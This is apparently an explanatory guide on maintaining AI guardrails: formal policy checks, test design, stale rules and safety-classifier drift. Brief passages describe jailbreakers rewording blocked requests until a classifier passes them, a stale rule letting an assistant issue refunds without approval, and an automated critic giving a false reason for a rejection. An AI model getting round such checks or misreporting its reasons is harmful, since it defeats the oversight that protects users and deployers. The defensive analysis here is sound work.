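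Before release, the deployer tests the policy in two steps, in the order that AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends. First, the solver generates scenarios from the rules, such as a part-time employee who is eligible for leave, and a person marks whether each could really happen. This step involves no translation, so a scenario that could not happen points to a fault in the rules. Then the deployer writes questions and answers with expected verdicts, which test the translation as well. When the tests pass, the deployer saves a version that nobody can alter and attaches it to a guardrail. The service only reports its findings, so the application needs code to decide whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

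### How mistakes in the policy show

When a test fails, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* advises checking the translation first. Most errors arise there, and changing a variable's description is less risky than changing a rule.

AWS considers a *bare assertion*, a rule without an "if", the most common and most damaging mistake. If the extraction produces `eligibleForParentalLeave` on its own, the policy treats everyone as always eligible. Text that describes someone as ineligible then contradicts the policy, and the service returns IMPOSSIBLE. The verdict definitions also imply a less visible effect, which is that any reply telling an employee she qualifies becomes VALID, even in her first week, unless another rule refuses leave. Bare assertions are appropriate only for limits that always hold, such as length of service never being negative.

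Contradictory rules also produce IMPOSSIBLE, and they often come from exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. An and colleagues found this in Ryanair's refund policy, which first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The extraction turned each passage into a separate rule and left the exception out of the first rule's conditions. In a test about a passenger denied boarding, the service returned IMPOSSIBLE and listed the two rules. In logic all rules apply at once, so the general rule's conditions have to include the exception.

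Removing a contradiction can create a gap. In one of AWS's examples, one rule grants leave to every full-time employee and another refuses it to anyone with six months' service or less. AWS suggests merging them into one rule that grants leave to full-time employees after more than six months. This removes the contradiction but also the refusal, so a reply that promises leave to an employee with three months' service would come back as SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. It is safer to narrow the rule that grants leave and keep the one that refuses it.

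Overlapping variables cause a TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS result even when the text is clear. If a policy contains both `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, one model may use the first and another the second. Merging the variables and updating the rules fixes this. Variables that no rule uses can cause the same problem and should be deleted.

Missing categories lead to TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS or NO_TRANSLATIONS. If the policy defines only parental, medical and bereavement leave, the models have no category for a question about jury service, and AWS recommends adding a value such as OTHER. TOO_COMPLEX means the text or the policy exceeds the service's processing limits, for example because a reply contains hundreds of claims or the rules use exponents. The deployer can then simplify the policy or split it by subject.

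### When two years become two months

All these mistakes produce a warning that a maintainer can look for, but an error in units may not. Suppose a full-time employee writes that she has worked at the company for 2 years, and the assistant correctly replies that she qualifies for parental leave. If the description of `tenureMonths` is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may translate "2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24.

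| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Full-time, `tenureMonths = 24` | Full-time, `tenureMonths = 2` |
| Is the service longer than 12 months? | Yes | No |
| What the rules imply | She is eligible | She is not eligible |
| Verdict on "You qualify" | VALID | INVALID |
| Verdict on "You do not qualify" | INVALID | VALID |

The solver correctly applies the refusal rule, because 2 is not greater than 12. But since the translation is wrong, the solver rejects the right answer and would supply a proof for the wrong one. Without the refusal rule, both answers would be SATISFIABLE under this translation, because the rule that grants leave does not apply to someone with two months' service. *LEANGUARD*, whose guardrail also relies on formal proofs, limits its guarantees to what follows from the formal specification and trusted inputs.

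Using three translators helps catch an error only if they disagree. If all three misread a vague description in the same way, they agree on a wrong translation, and it gets full confidence. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which translates reasoning problems into logic, therefore reports separately how many translations run and how many of those give the right answer. Deployers need to measure both too, because a low rate of error messages doesn't show that the translations are correct.

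AWS's remedy for unit errors is a fuller description that gives the unit, the words people use and a conversion, such as "2 years = 24 months". A range limit also catches some of these errors. If the policy requires an interest rate to be between 0 and 1, translating "5%" as 5 breaks the limit, and the check returns IMPOSSIBLE. But "0.5%" translated as 0.5 would pass, and so would "2 years" of service translated as 2 months, because both are possible values.

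### What "up to 99%" measures

When Amazon released the service in August 2025, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gave neither a dataset nor a definition for the figure in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later restricted it to "unambiguous translations". The research paper does explain how it arrived at a figure above 99%, but it calls the measure *soundness*:

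soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents answered by human annotators. They generated wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a "yes". The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They tested each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

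| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Judge model, three agreeing verdicts | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| Judge model with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
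| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled replies | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was therefore 42.4%. The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. A guardrail that approved nothing would reach 100% soundness and 33% accuracy, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They defend the trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do far more harm than an unnecessary human review. Soundness also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The service approved 1.8% of the wrong answers, so if every answer had been wrong, its soundness would have been 98.2%.

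The main test put the service at a disadvantage in one respect, because nobody had reviewed the extracted policies. In the Ryanair study, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the study contained only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%. The team had also used some of the tests while correcting the policy. The wrong answers in the main test were artificial, and An and colleagues note that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes.

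An application can recover some of the rejected answers by sending the solver's feedback to the chatbot and asking for a revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. But the same service judged the revised answers, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. In a separate experiment with 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, one revised answer ended up as VALID after at most ten rounds, compared with nine when the three-verdict judge model replaced the solver.

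### Repairs that the software proposes

Correcting a policy by hand takes time, and in June 2026 Amazon added two workflows to reduce the work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one that starts from failing tests and identifies changes that would make them pass. The other rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions to reduce ambiguous translations.

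A person must still write the tests, decide the expected verdict for each, and approve the proposed changes. In the web console, the maintainer reviews the changes and selects "Accept changes". Through the programming interface, the maintainer downloads the revised policy and uploads it as the new draft with a separate command. A company could script this without anyone reading the result.

The approval matters because the workflow treats the tests as correct. If a test wrongly lists an employee with six months' service as eligible, the workflow may change a correct rule to make the test pass. A reviewer should therefore check each change against the policy document as well as the test results, and withhold some tests from the workflow.

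### Searching for counterexamples

Amazon's workflow can repair only errors that show up in the tests. SCOPE, Mazza and Levi's method for splitting a policy into smaller questions, also generates new tests. It produces a Python program that contains predicates and *extractors*, which are ordinary functions that pull out a value or a passage, such as a word count or the agent's last reply. The program also selects the text for each predicate, and it can repeat a check or include a question only when an earlier answer makes it relevant.

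After each revision, language models acting as adversaries write cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy. One adversary reads the whole program and looks for policy clauses the program omits or combines wrongly. Others examine one predicate each. A strong teacher model then labels each case using the full policy, without seeing the adversary's intended label. Cases where the two labels agree join the training pool. Another model traces each failure to a predicate or to the code, and must base every proposed change on a clause of the policy.

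In one task, the program audits an automated critic that checks fitness messages, which may contain only one sentence each. An adversary wrote a message with two sentences and had the critic reject it for containing "three separate statements joined by semicolons". The program confirmed that the message broke the limit but never checked the critic's reason, so it accepted the rejection, although the policy counts a false reason as an error. Writing a policy as code can also bring back the brittleness of keyword rules inside an extractor. The same draft program detected a new sentence by looking for a full stop followed by a capital letter, so it would have counted "Ask Dr. Lee about stretching" as two sentences.

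Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on 562 human-labelled cases from four tasks. One was the critic audit. The other three were deciding whether a support agent had escalated correctly, whether a research agent's plan was valid, and which parts of a financial dashboard a user meant. The table gives results with gpt-5.4-nano, the weakest of the three models they used to answer the predicates. AFlow is a rival method that searches for a sequence of model calls.

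| Task | Test cases | Best automatically improved prompt | AFlow | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic audit | 71 | 69% | 83% | 85% |
| Escalation | 286 | 61% | 86% | 82% |
| Research plan | 81 | 66% | 75% | 87% |
| Dashboard (overlap with the correct set) | 124 | 56% | 68% | 78% |

Across all three models, SCOPE came first or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, and AFlow won the other two, both on escalation. To measure what the adversaries contribute, Mazza and Levi ran the search five times with them and five times without. The adversaries raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.9% on the critic audit, from 81.3% to 86.5% on research plans and from 74.4% to 78.2% on the dashboard, but made no difference on escalation. All three gains were significant in a one-sided test, but only the gain on research plans would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four tasks.

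The programs also gave more consistent results, though consistent results can still be wrong. Mazza and Levi ran the dashboard task five times with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3-235B. With SCOPE's program, the result changed at least once in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for gpt-5.5 and 26% for gemini-3.1-pro when those models received the whole task. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the policy, because the models differed and only gpt-5.5 and gemini-3.1-pro reasoned before answering.

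Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as both teacher and adversary, so agreement between their labels is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers. The method also discards the cases on which they disagree, which a deployer would probably want to see because they may point to an unclear policy.

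In one published counterexample, the correct label depends on how the policy is read. A customer asks for a refund for a blender that has not arrived. She asks again after reporting that the tracking page shows a signed delivery, and a third time after checking with everyone at her address. The policy requires a human agent after three requests, but does not count a message with new information that changes the situation. According to the label, the delivery report changes the situation, so the agent was right not to escalate. A support manager might well decide that someone who has asked for the same refund three times should speak to a person. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they come from human-labelled cases, but a deployer who adopts the method should have its own staff read a sample of the teacher's labels.

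### Six tests for one rule

A small set of tests can catch the errors described above, whether people or software write the rule. One example is a policy that grants parental leave to full-time employees who have more than 12 complete months of service and are not on probation, and to no one else. In each test, the assistant replies, "You qualify for parental leave."

| Test | What the employee writes | Expected verdict | A mistake it would catch |
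|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the rule | "I am full-time, not on probation, and have 30 months of service" | VALID | The rule that grants leave is missing |
| Violates the rule | The same, with 3 months | INVALID | The refusal rule is missing |
| Last case below the boundary | The same, with 12 months | INVALID | The rule uses "at least 12" instead of "more than 12" |
| First case above the boundary | The same, with 13 months | VALID | The rule contains a higher number, such as 24 |
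| Exception | "I am full-time, on probation, and have 30 months of service" | INVALID | The extraction dropped the exception |
| Paraphrase | "I work full hours, I finished my probation, and I've been here two years" | VALID | The translation turns two years into two months |

Boundary tests are worth writing even for a rule that looks obvious. In one of AWS's examples, the source document requires "12+ months" of service, but the rule requires more than 12. The rule therefore excludes an employee with exactly 12 months, whom most readers would take "12+" to include. For the shop's refund limit, the boundary tests are refunds of $50.00 and $50.01.

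Someone who knows the policy should write down the expected verdicts before running the tests, because it is easy to accept a plausible verdict after seeing it. Each further exception needs its own test, as does each case where two rules apply at once. The paraphrase test needs several runs, since the models may translate the same sentence differently each time. Saved tests can be rerun after changes to the policy or the software.

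## Finding rules that have gone stale

A rule can pass every test at release and become wrong later, even if nobody edits it. The signs depend on what changed, and some stale rules give no sign.

### How a correct rule becomes wrong

An outdated rule usually keeps firing after a policy or law changes. If the shop raises its refund limit from $50 to $100 but nobody updates the rule, the guardrail still holds $80 refunds for approval about as often as before, so the firing counts look normal. The staff who handle approvals might notice that they now approve every refund between $50 and $100 as a formality, but only if someone asks them.

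Renaming a tool or data field has the opposite effect, because the rule no longer matches anything. As customers adopt new slang for a forbidden product, a keyword rule catches fewer messages each month, but it still catches those that use the old word. Rules that check a language model's internal state, instead of its text, can stop working when the supplier replaces the model.

A later rule can also make an earlier one useless. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes this in payment fraud detection, where a trained model scores each transaction and written rules then accept it, decline it or send it to an analyst. If several rules fire, the one with the highest priority decides. In the paper's illustration, a rule that sends transactions to analysts is mostly right when it is new. The team then adds one rule that accepts transactions and another that declines them. The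 original rule, though unchanged, ends up sending analysts only legitimate transactions. The same could happen at the shop if it added a high-priority rule approving all refunds for loyalty scheme members. The $50 limit would then no longer apply to them, even if nobody intended this.

### A refund rule that stops firing

Suppose the shop's refund rule looks like this:

`if tool == "issue_refund" and amount > 50 and not approved: block`

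In March, the payments team replaces `issue_refund` with `create_refund`, a tool that does the same thing. The assistant receives a description of the new tool and uses it correctly. But the guardrail's approval rule still matches only the name `issue_refund`, so when the assistant tries to refund $80, the rule doesn't apply and the refund goes through without approval.

The software reports no error, because it is normal for a rule's condition to be false. Customers who receive their money don't complain. The weekly report shows no blocked refunds, which a manager could easily take as good news.

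The rule's saved test may not help either, because it can go stale along with the rule. If the test sends the guardrail a handwritten call to `issue_refund` for $80, the guardrail still blocks the call and the test passes.

A simple program can catch this kind of fault on the first day by comparing every tool and field name in the rules with the current list of tools. The shop can also make the guardrail refuse calls to any unregistered tool. The first refund after the change would then fail visibly, but calls would also fail whenever someone added a tool and forgot to register it. Neither precaution helps if a name stays the same but its meaning changes, for example if "amount" switches from dollars to cents.

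### Hospital alerts that failed unnoticed

Hospitals have had the same problem with the rules that remind doctors of tests and treatments. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Like a guardrail's rules, the hospital's rules depended on codes and services that other people maintained, although they used no language model.

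One rule suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Doctors still saw the reminder for patients already taking the drug, who kept the old code, but not for patients who started later. Because the rule applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect for the first year. The number of reminders then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration.

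To estimate how many reminders were missing, the team fitted a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, 71% of that number. A monitor that looked only for rules that did not fire at all would have missed the fault.

The team then plotted the counts for all 201 active rules. One graph showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual. Someone had added conditions on the patient's gender and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake. Neither condition listed any accepted values, so both were always false and the rule could not fire. The trend implied 176,708 missing reminders over 850 days. The number of children affected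 was probably much lower, because one visit could produce the same reminder several times.

It was hard to find out what had happened. Staff had to record every edit by hand in a separate database, but the database had no entry for this rule after 2006. A software fault had made the automatic log unreliable. The team had to restore old backup tapes to see the extra conditions.

The other two faults made rules fire too often, and users reported them almost immediately. In one, the system produced 1.24 million reminders after a software upgrade, compared with about 381,000 expected from the trend. One reminder suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. In the other, a drug classification service wrongly reported that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the system suggested aspirin or similar drugs for heart patients who were already taking them.

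A guardrail's users are likely to behave the same way. Customers complain when the shop refuses a refund, but not when it pays one that should have needed approval. Wright and colleagues also surveyed hospital information chiefs. Of the 29 who replied, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine had found some through ongoing testing. Changes to codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 of their sites. The respondents came from a professional mailing list and do not represent hospitals in general, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including problems with changed code sets and software upgrades.

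### When a silent rule is probably broken

How much a maintainer can infer from a silent rule depends on how often it normally fires. If firings are independent of one another and a working rule averages λ firings in a period, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it doesn't fire at all in that period:

P(no firings) = e^(−λ)

| Normal rate | Length of silence | Expected firings (λ) | Chance of this silence if the rule works |
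|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a week | 1 week | 40 | About 4 in a billion billion |
| 1 a month | 1 month | 1 | 37% |
| 1 a month | 3 months | 3 | 5% |
| 1 a year | 1 year | 1 | 37% |
| 1 a year | 3 years | 3 | 5% |

If the refund rule normally fires 40 times a week, a silent week almost certainly means something has changed. The rule may be broken, or the shop may have stopped offering large refunds. A rule that normally fires once a month has to be silent for three months before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then, if the shop has 40 such rules and all of them work, about two will be silent in any given quarter.

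The probability that a silent rule still works can be much higher than 5%. Suppose that 1,000 rules each fire once a month on average when working, and that 20 of them broke before the quarter began. All 20 will be silent, but so will about 49 (5%) of the 980 working rules. About 29% of the silent rules are therefore broken, so a maintainer who investigates all of them should expect mostly false alarms.

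Real firings also come in clusters. If an assistant retries each blocked refund ten times, an average of 40 firings a week comes from only four customers. The chance of a week with no such customers is e^(−4), or about 2%, so a working system would have a silent week about once a year. Counting customers or conversations instead of firings mostly solves this problem.

Detecting a partial failure requires counts from a longer period. If a fault like the one in the thyroid reminder cut the refund rule's firings from 40 a week to 28, one week's count would be weak evidence of a fault, because a working rule fires 28 times or fewer in about 3% of weeks. Over four weeks, the total would be 112 instead of 160, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But a comparison with the previous month can miss a gradual decline, because each month looks much like the one before. The maintainer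 should also compare the count with the same period a year earlier, adjusted for changes in traffic.

Counting how often a rule fires is almost useless when the rule blocks something rare and serious, such as exporting the whole customer database. If attempts occur once a year on average, the rule has to go three years without firing before the gap is significant at the 5% level. The shop needs to test such a rule by planting a case that it should block.

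### Why rule sets grow

After an incident, someone writes a rule or an exception to prevent a repeat, and a test confirms that it works. No such test confirms that a rule is safe to delete. If nobody remembers why a rule exists, the person who deletes it will be blamed if the problem it prevented returns. Leaving it in place has almost no downside for that person, so rules accumulate.

Long-run evidence of this comes from rule-based systems much older than language models. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to work out which components each order needed. XCON had 772 rules in 1980. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still produced satisfactory results, but it was becoming harder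 to change, so Digital began writing a successor in a new rule language intended to make maintenance easier.

AT&T had a similar experience with a system that configured telephone equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reported that some of the company's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The main problem for the engineers who maintained the system was that they did not control when the changes came. Both companies' product ranges changed constantly, and some of XCON's growth presumably came from new products. A shop's refund rules may change far less often. A deployer can get a better estimate for its own guardrail by counting how often its policy and tools changed in the past year.

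*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) draws on several years of logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which uses a method called Ripple-Down Rules. When the system reaches a wrong conclusion, an expert corrects it by attaching an exception to the rule responsible. Experts were still adding knowledge years later, and each addition remained quick regardless of the rule collection's size or age. The logs measure how easy it is to add rules, but not how many of the old ones are still needed.

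Aparício and colleagues at Feedzai, the company that deployed the rules, tried to answer that second question for two online merchants. Using six months of past transactions, they calculated what the system would have decided with different rules switched off. Their software chose which rules to remove based on the earlier months, and they checked the result on a later one. For the first merchant, it removed about half of the 193 rules, and the system kept 95% of its original *recall*, the share of fraud it caught. For the second, it removed about 80% of the rules without raising the false positive rate.

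Many of the second merchant's rules seem to have been interchangeable, since trying random combinations and keeping the best worked about as well as a more elaborate search. The choice of rules to remove also depended on which months of data the software used. For any two periods, the rules marked for removal in both made up 57% to 79% of those marked in either, compared with 82% to 95% for the first merchant. So the result is better evidence that the systems had too many rules than that any particular rule was unnecessary.

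These experiments could not show how criminals would react once a rule was gone. The first merchant's target also allowed the system to miss one in 20 of the frauds it used to catch. For a guardrail, the missed case could be the most damaging one. Software that counts every case equally will tend to remove a rule that prevents one disaster a year, because a month of data probably contains no such disaster.

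Removing one rule can also make another fire less often. The second merchant had rules that put suspicious customers on a blocklist and other rules that declined purchases by anyone on it. If the merchant switches off a blocklisting rule, fewer customers go on the list and the rules that decline their purchases fire less often. Aparício and colleagues therefore recalculated the blocklist for every combination of rules they tried. Judging each rule separately by how often it was right would have missed this dependence.

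### Seeing what an edit changes

When someone edits or deletes a rule, a reviewer has to work out how the guardrail's behaviour will change, and reading the code is an unreliable way to do this. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied this problem in policies that control who may open which files in cloud storage. These policies consist of rules that allow or deny requests, and a denial always overrides a permission.

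PolicySummarizer converts a policy into a finite-state automaton, a mathematical model that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. From this it derives a text pattern describing the files that people can open. The pattern is exact but often unreadable. In one example, the pattern for a musician's policy, which gave access to the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another, had more than 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens the pattern. To check the short version, the tool counts the file names, up to a fixed length, that match both versions and divides by the number that match at least one. If the result is below a threshold that the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. To compare two policies, it describes the requests that only the old one allows and those that only the new one allows.

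Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool with 41 graduate students and software engineers. In one task, they read a policy with several narrow rules and one broad rule that gave access to all the storage. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests.

| Question | Correct from the policy's code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Which files does the policy open? | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
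| Name an open file outside the intended folder | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Which files did the change open? (none) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| Which files did the change close? (none) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The gains were statistically significant on every question except the second. Everyone used the code first and the tool second, on the same policies, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would correct about half of a participant's errors, but it would have to correct more than 88% to explain the three significant gains. That estimate comes from only 12 people who got the second question wrong at first, but the gap is large.

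The rise from 39% to 93% comes from a case where nothing had changed between the two policies, so participants only had to avoid seeing a difference that wasn't there. The study did not test whether they would notice a small but real difference. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler program that checks only whether two policies are equivalent could also have answered the last two questions.

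Asking a language model to review the edit was not a good substitute. The reasoning models in the study, including Grok 3, described policies fluently but correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a given request only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

In a guardrail, this kind of tool suits rules about names, amounts and other fields. It could show a reviewer that an edit had stopped a rule from ever firing, as happened with the lead reminder. It cannot help with a predicate such as "the request is harmful", because a judge model decides whether that is true. It also cannot detect that a rule still enforces last year's refund limit.

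### Reviewing the rules

No single check finds every kind of stale rule, so a review has to combine several.

| Step | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give each rule an owner | Changes in policy or tools that the owner hears about | Changes nobody mentions to the owner, and rules whose owner has left |
| Record the reason for the rule | Rules whose purpose has disappeared | Reasons too vague to check, such as "safety" |
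| Set an expiry date | Rules that nobody has looked at for a long time | Faults that arise before the date, and rules renewed without reading |
| Compare names with the current tools | Renamed or deleted tools and fields | Fields that keep their name and change their meaning |
| Count firings | Frequent rules that stop or slow down | Rare rules, and rules that enforce an old policy at the usual rate |
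| Check for conflicts | Contradictions, and rules that can never affect a decision | Rules that agree with one another but not with the policy |
| Plant tests | Faults anywhere between the request and the block | Any situation that nobody thought to plant |
| Try out deletions | Rules that no longer contribute anything | Rare harm, and attackers who adapt after the deletion |

The owner should be someone who hears about changes early. For the refund rule, that is probably a member of the payments team, who would have known about the new tool weeks before the engineer who maintains the guardrail. The recorded reason should name the policy clause or incident behind the rule, so a later reader can check whether it still applies. An expiry date should normally trigger a review. Switching the rule off automatically is reasonable for a seasonal keyword list but dangerous for a limit on payments.

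A solver can do much of the conflict checking. For each rule, the maintainer asks it for a case in which the rule fires and no higher-priority rule decides the outcome. If no such case exists, the rule has no effect. The check would have caught the lead reminder, whose extra conditions could never be true. To catch the refund rule, the maintainer also has to give the solver the list of current tools, because otherwise it can construct a call to `issue_refund`, a tool that no longer exists.

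A planted test should follow the same path as a real request. A staff member uses a test account to ask the assistant for an $80 refund, then checks that a request for approval appears and that no money moves. The assistant will choose whichever tool it currently has, so the test can't go stale the way the handwritten one did. If the assistant declines the refund itself, the request never reaches the rule, so the shop also needs a test that builds a call directly from the current tool's description. The shop must leave planted tests out of the firing counts, or a rule that no longer catches real refunds will still look active.

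Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system after any change to the rules and after major software upgrades. The tests should include rules that nobody meant to change, and someone other than the rule's author should run them. They suspect that whoever broke the lead reminder had meant to edit a different rule, in which case the hospital's tests at the time would have covered only that rule.

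To test deleting a rule, the shop keeps it running but has it only record what it would have blocked. If the rule also adds customers to a blocklist, that has to stop too, or the trial won't measure the full effect of deleting the rule. After three months, someone reads the recorded cases. Suppose there are 60, all harmless. Up to about 5% of the cases the rule catches could still be harmful, because at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no harmful cases about one time in 20. That may be acceptable for a rule against rude words, but not for one that protects the customer database. The shop should keep the database rule as long as the reason for it still holds, and use planted tests to check that it works.

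## Measuring how a safety classifier gets worse over time

Maintainers can see what is wrong with a stale rule by reading it, but they can't inspect a classifier this way, and the harm it misses reaches users without leaving a record. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies the correct labels. Deployers therefore need an audit to measure the decline, and the result depends heavily on which traffic they sample and where they set the threshold.

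### Why classifiers decline

New kinds of input are the most familiar reason a classifier gets worse. Customers adopt new slang, write in other languages or ask about products that did not exist when the classifier was trained. The classifier may then miss more harmful messages, block more harmless ones, or both.

A change in the share of harmful traffic can make the classifier look worse even if both of its error rates stay the same. Suppose it misses 0.2% of harmful prompts and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of the traffic is harmful, 83% of the blocked prompts are harmful. If the harmful share of traffic falls to 0.05%, only 33% of the blocked prompts are harmful, so someone who reads them would see a much larger share of mistakes.

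The meaning of "violation" can also change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guardrails on this with pairs in which a new policy reverses the correct answer. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a clause to a text policy that made it a violation for an assistant to agree to a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers whose training did not cover such violations caught them about 12 percentage points less often than the kinds they had been trained on. A third, whose training did cover them, caught 91%.

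Finally, people adapt to the filter. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that attackers keep designing new methods to get past defences already in use. Whether ordinary new inputs cause errors is partly a matter of luck, but someone who rewords a blocked request until it passes is searching for the classifier's weak spots. Performance can then fall suddenly, so six stable months are weak evidence that the next six will be stable.

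Knowing why a classifier got worse helps in fixing it, because new slang calls for new training examples, whereas a new policy makes some of the old ones wrong. Updating the host model can also degrade classifiers that rely on its internal representations of text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which tiny shifts in these representations left one classifier no more accurate than guessing.

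### A detector that failed from the start

Sometimes a classifier was wrong for its traffic from the first day. A team that first measures errors six months after release can easily mistake this for drift. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe such a case at IBM, where they built a detector for text about self-harm.

Zhang and Ren trained the self-harm detector on Reddit posts, counting those from a forum about suicide as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On posts held back for testing, it missed 4.0% of the self-harm and flagged 1.8% of the harmless posts. They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and replies from IBM's internal logs of language model use, keeping only texts on which five annotators agreed. Accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.4%, but the detector missed 64% of the self-harm.

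The published rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 texts concerned self-harm. The detector caught 32 of them, missed 57 and flagged 74 harmless texts. A program that called every text harmless would have been slightly more accurate, at 99.6%.

The detector was much worse at recognising self-harm in the logs than in the test, but its over-blocking rate fell from 1.8% to 0.4%. Zhang and Ren stress the false alarms, because 70% of its flags on the logs were wrong, compared with 2% in the test. The rarity of self-harm in the logs is enough to explain this difference, since about half of the test posts concerned self-harm. With the same error rates as in the test, the detector would have caught about 85 of the 89 self-harm texts in the logs and flagged about 350 harmless ones, so 80% of its flags would have been wrong.

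The paper reports five experiments: this comparison, two on machine-written text and two on retraining. Zhang and Ren suspected that language models write differently from people, so they ran the test posts through a paraphrasing model. The detector missed 30.2% of the self-harm in the paraphrases, compared with 4.0% in the original posts. To check that the meaning had survived, they scored how similar each post was to its paraphrase, and more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8. This check is weak, because one published paraphrase scored 0.91 even though it dropped about half of the post, including the writer's statement that they felt alone. Some of the paraphrases may no longer have expressed self-harm clearly.

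They also suspected that people use language models for far more subjects than the two forums cover. They had people review the log texts that the detector had flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third, "neutral" class. The new model's final answer is still yes or no. For comparison, they trained a two-class model in which the false alarms replaced the teenagers' posts. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

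| Detector, tested on the logs | Self-harm texts missed, of 89 | Harmless texts flagged, of 19,911 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 (64%) | 74 (0.37%) |
| Three classes, with log texts | 6 (6.7%) | 18 (0.09%) |
| Two classes, with log texts | 4 (4.5%) | 28 (0.14%) |

Both remedies worked far better than the original, and they differed by only two missed texts, which is too few to choose between them. IBM seems to have kept the three-class version, since *OneShield* (2025), a later description of the company's guardrail, lists the same three kinds of training data. The gains could be smaller elsewhere, because the new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark. On two public benchmarks, the retrained detectors still had high accuracy but low precision and recall. Zhang and Ren blame wrong labels and the scarcity of self-harm in those benchmarks. Their reviewers also read only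 what the old detector had flagged, so the method does not collect the self-harm that the detector missed.

General-purpose guardrail models may have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten of them, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts. This may be because the models had seen public benchmark prompts during training, which would mean their benchmark scores were too high from the outset.

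### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of decline over time. A *jailbreak* is a prompt worded to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023.

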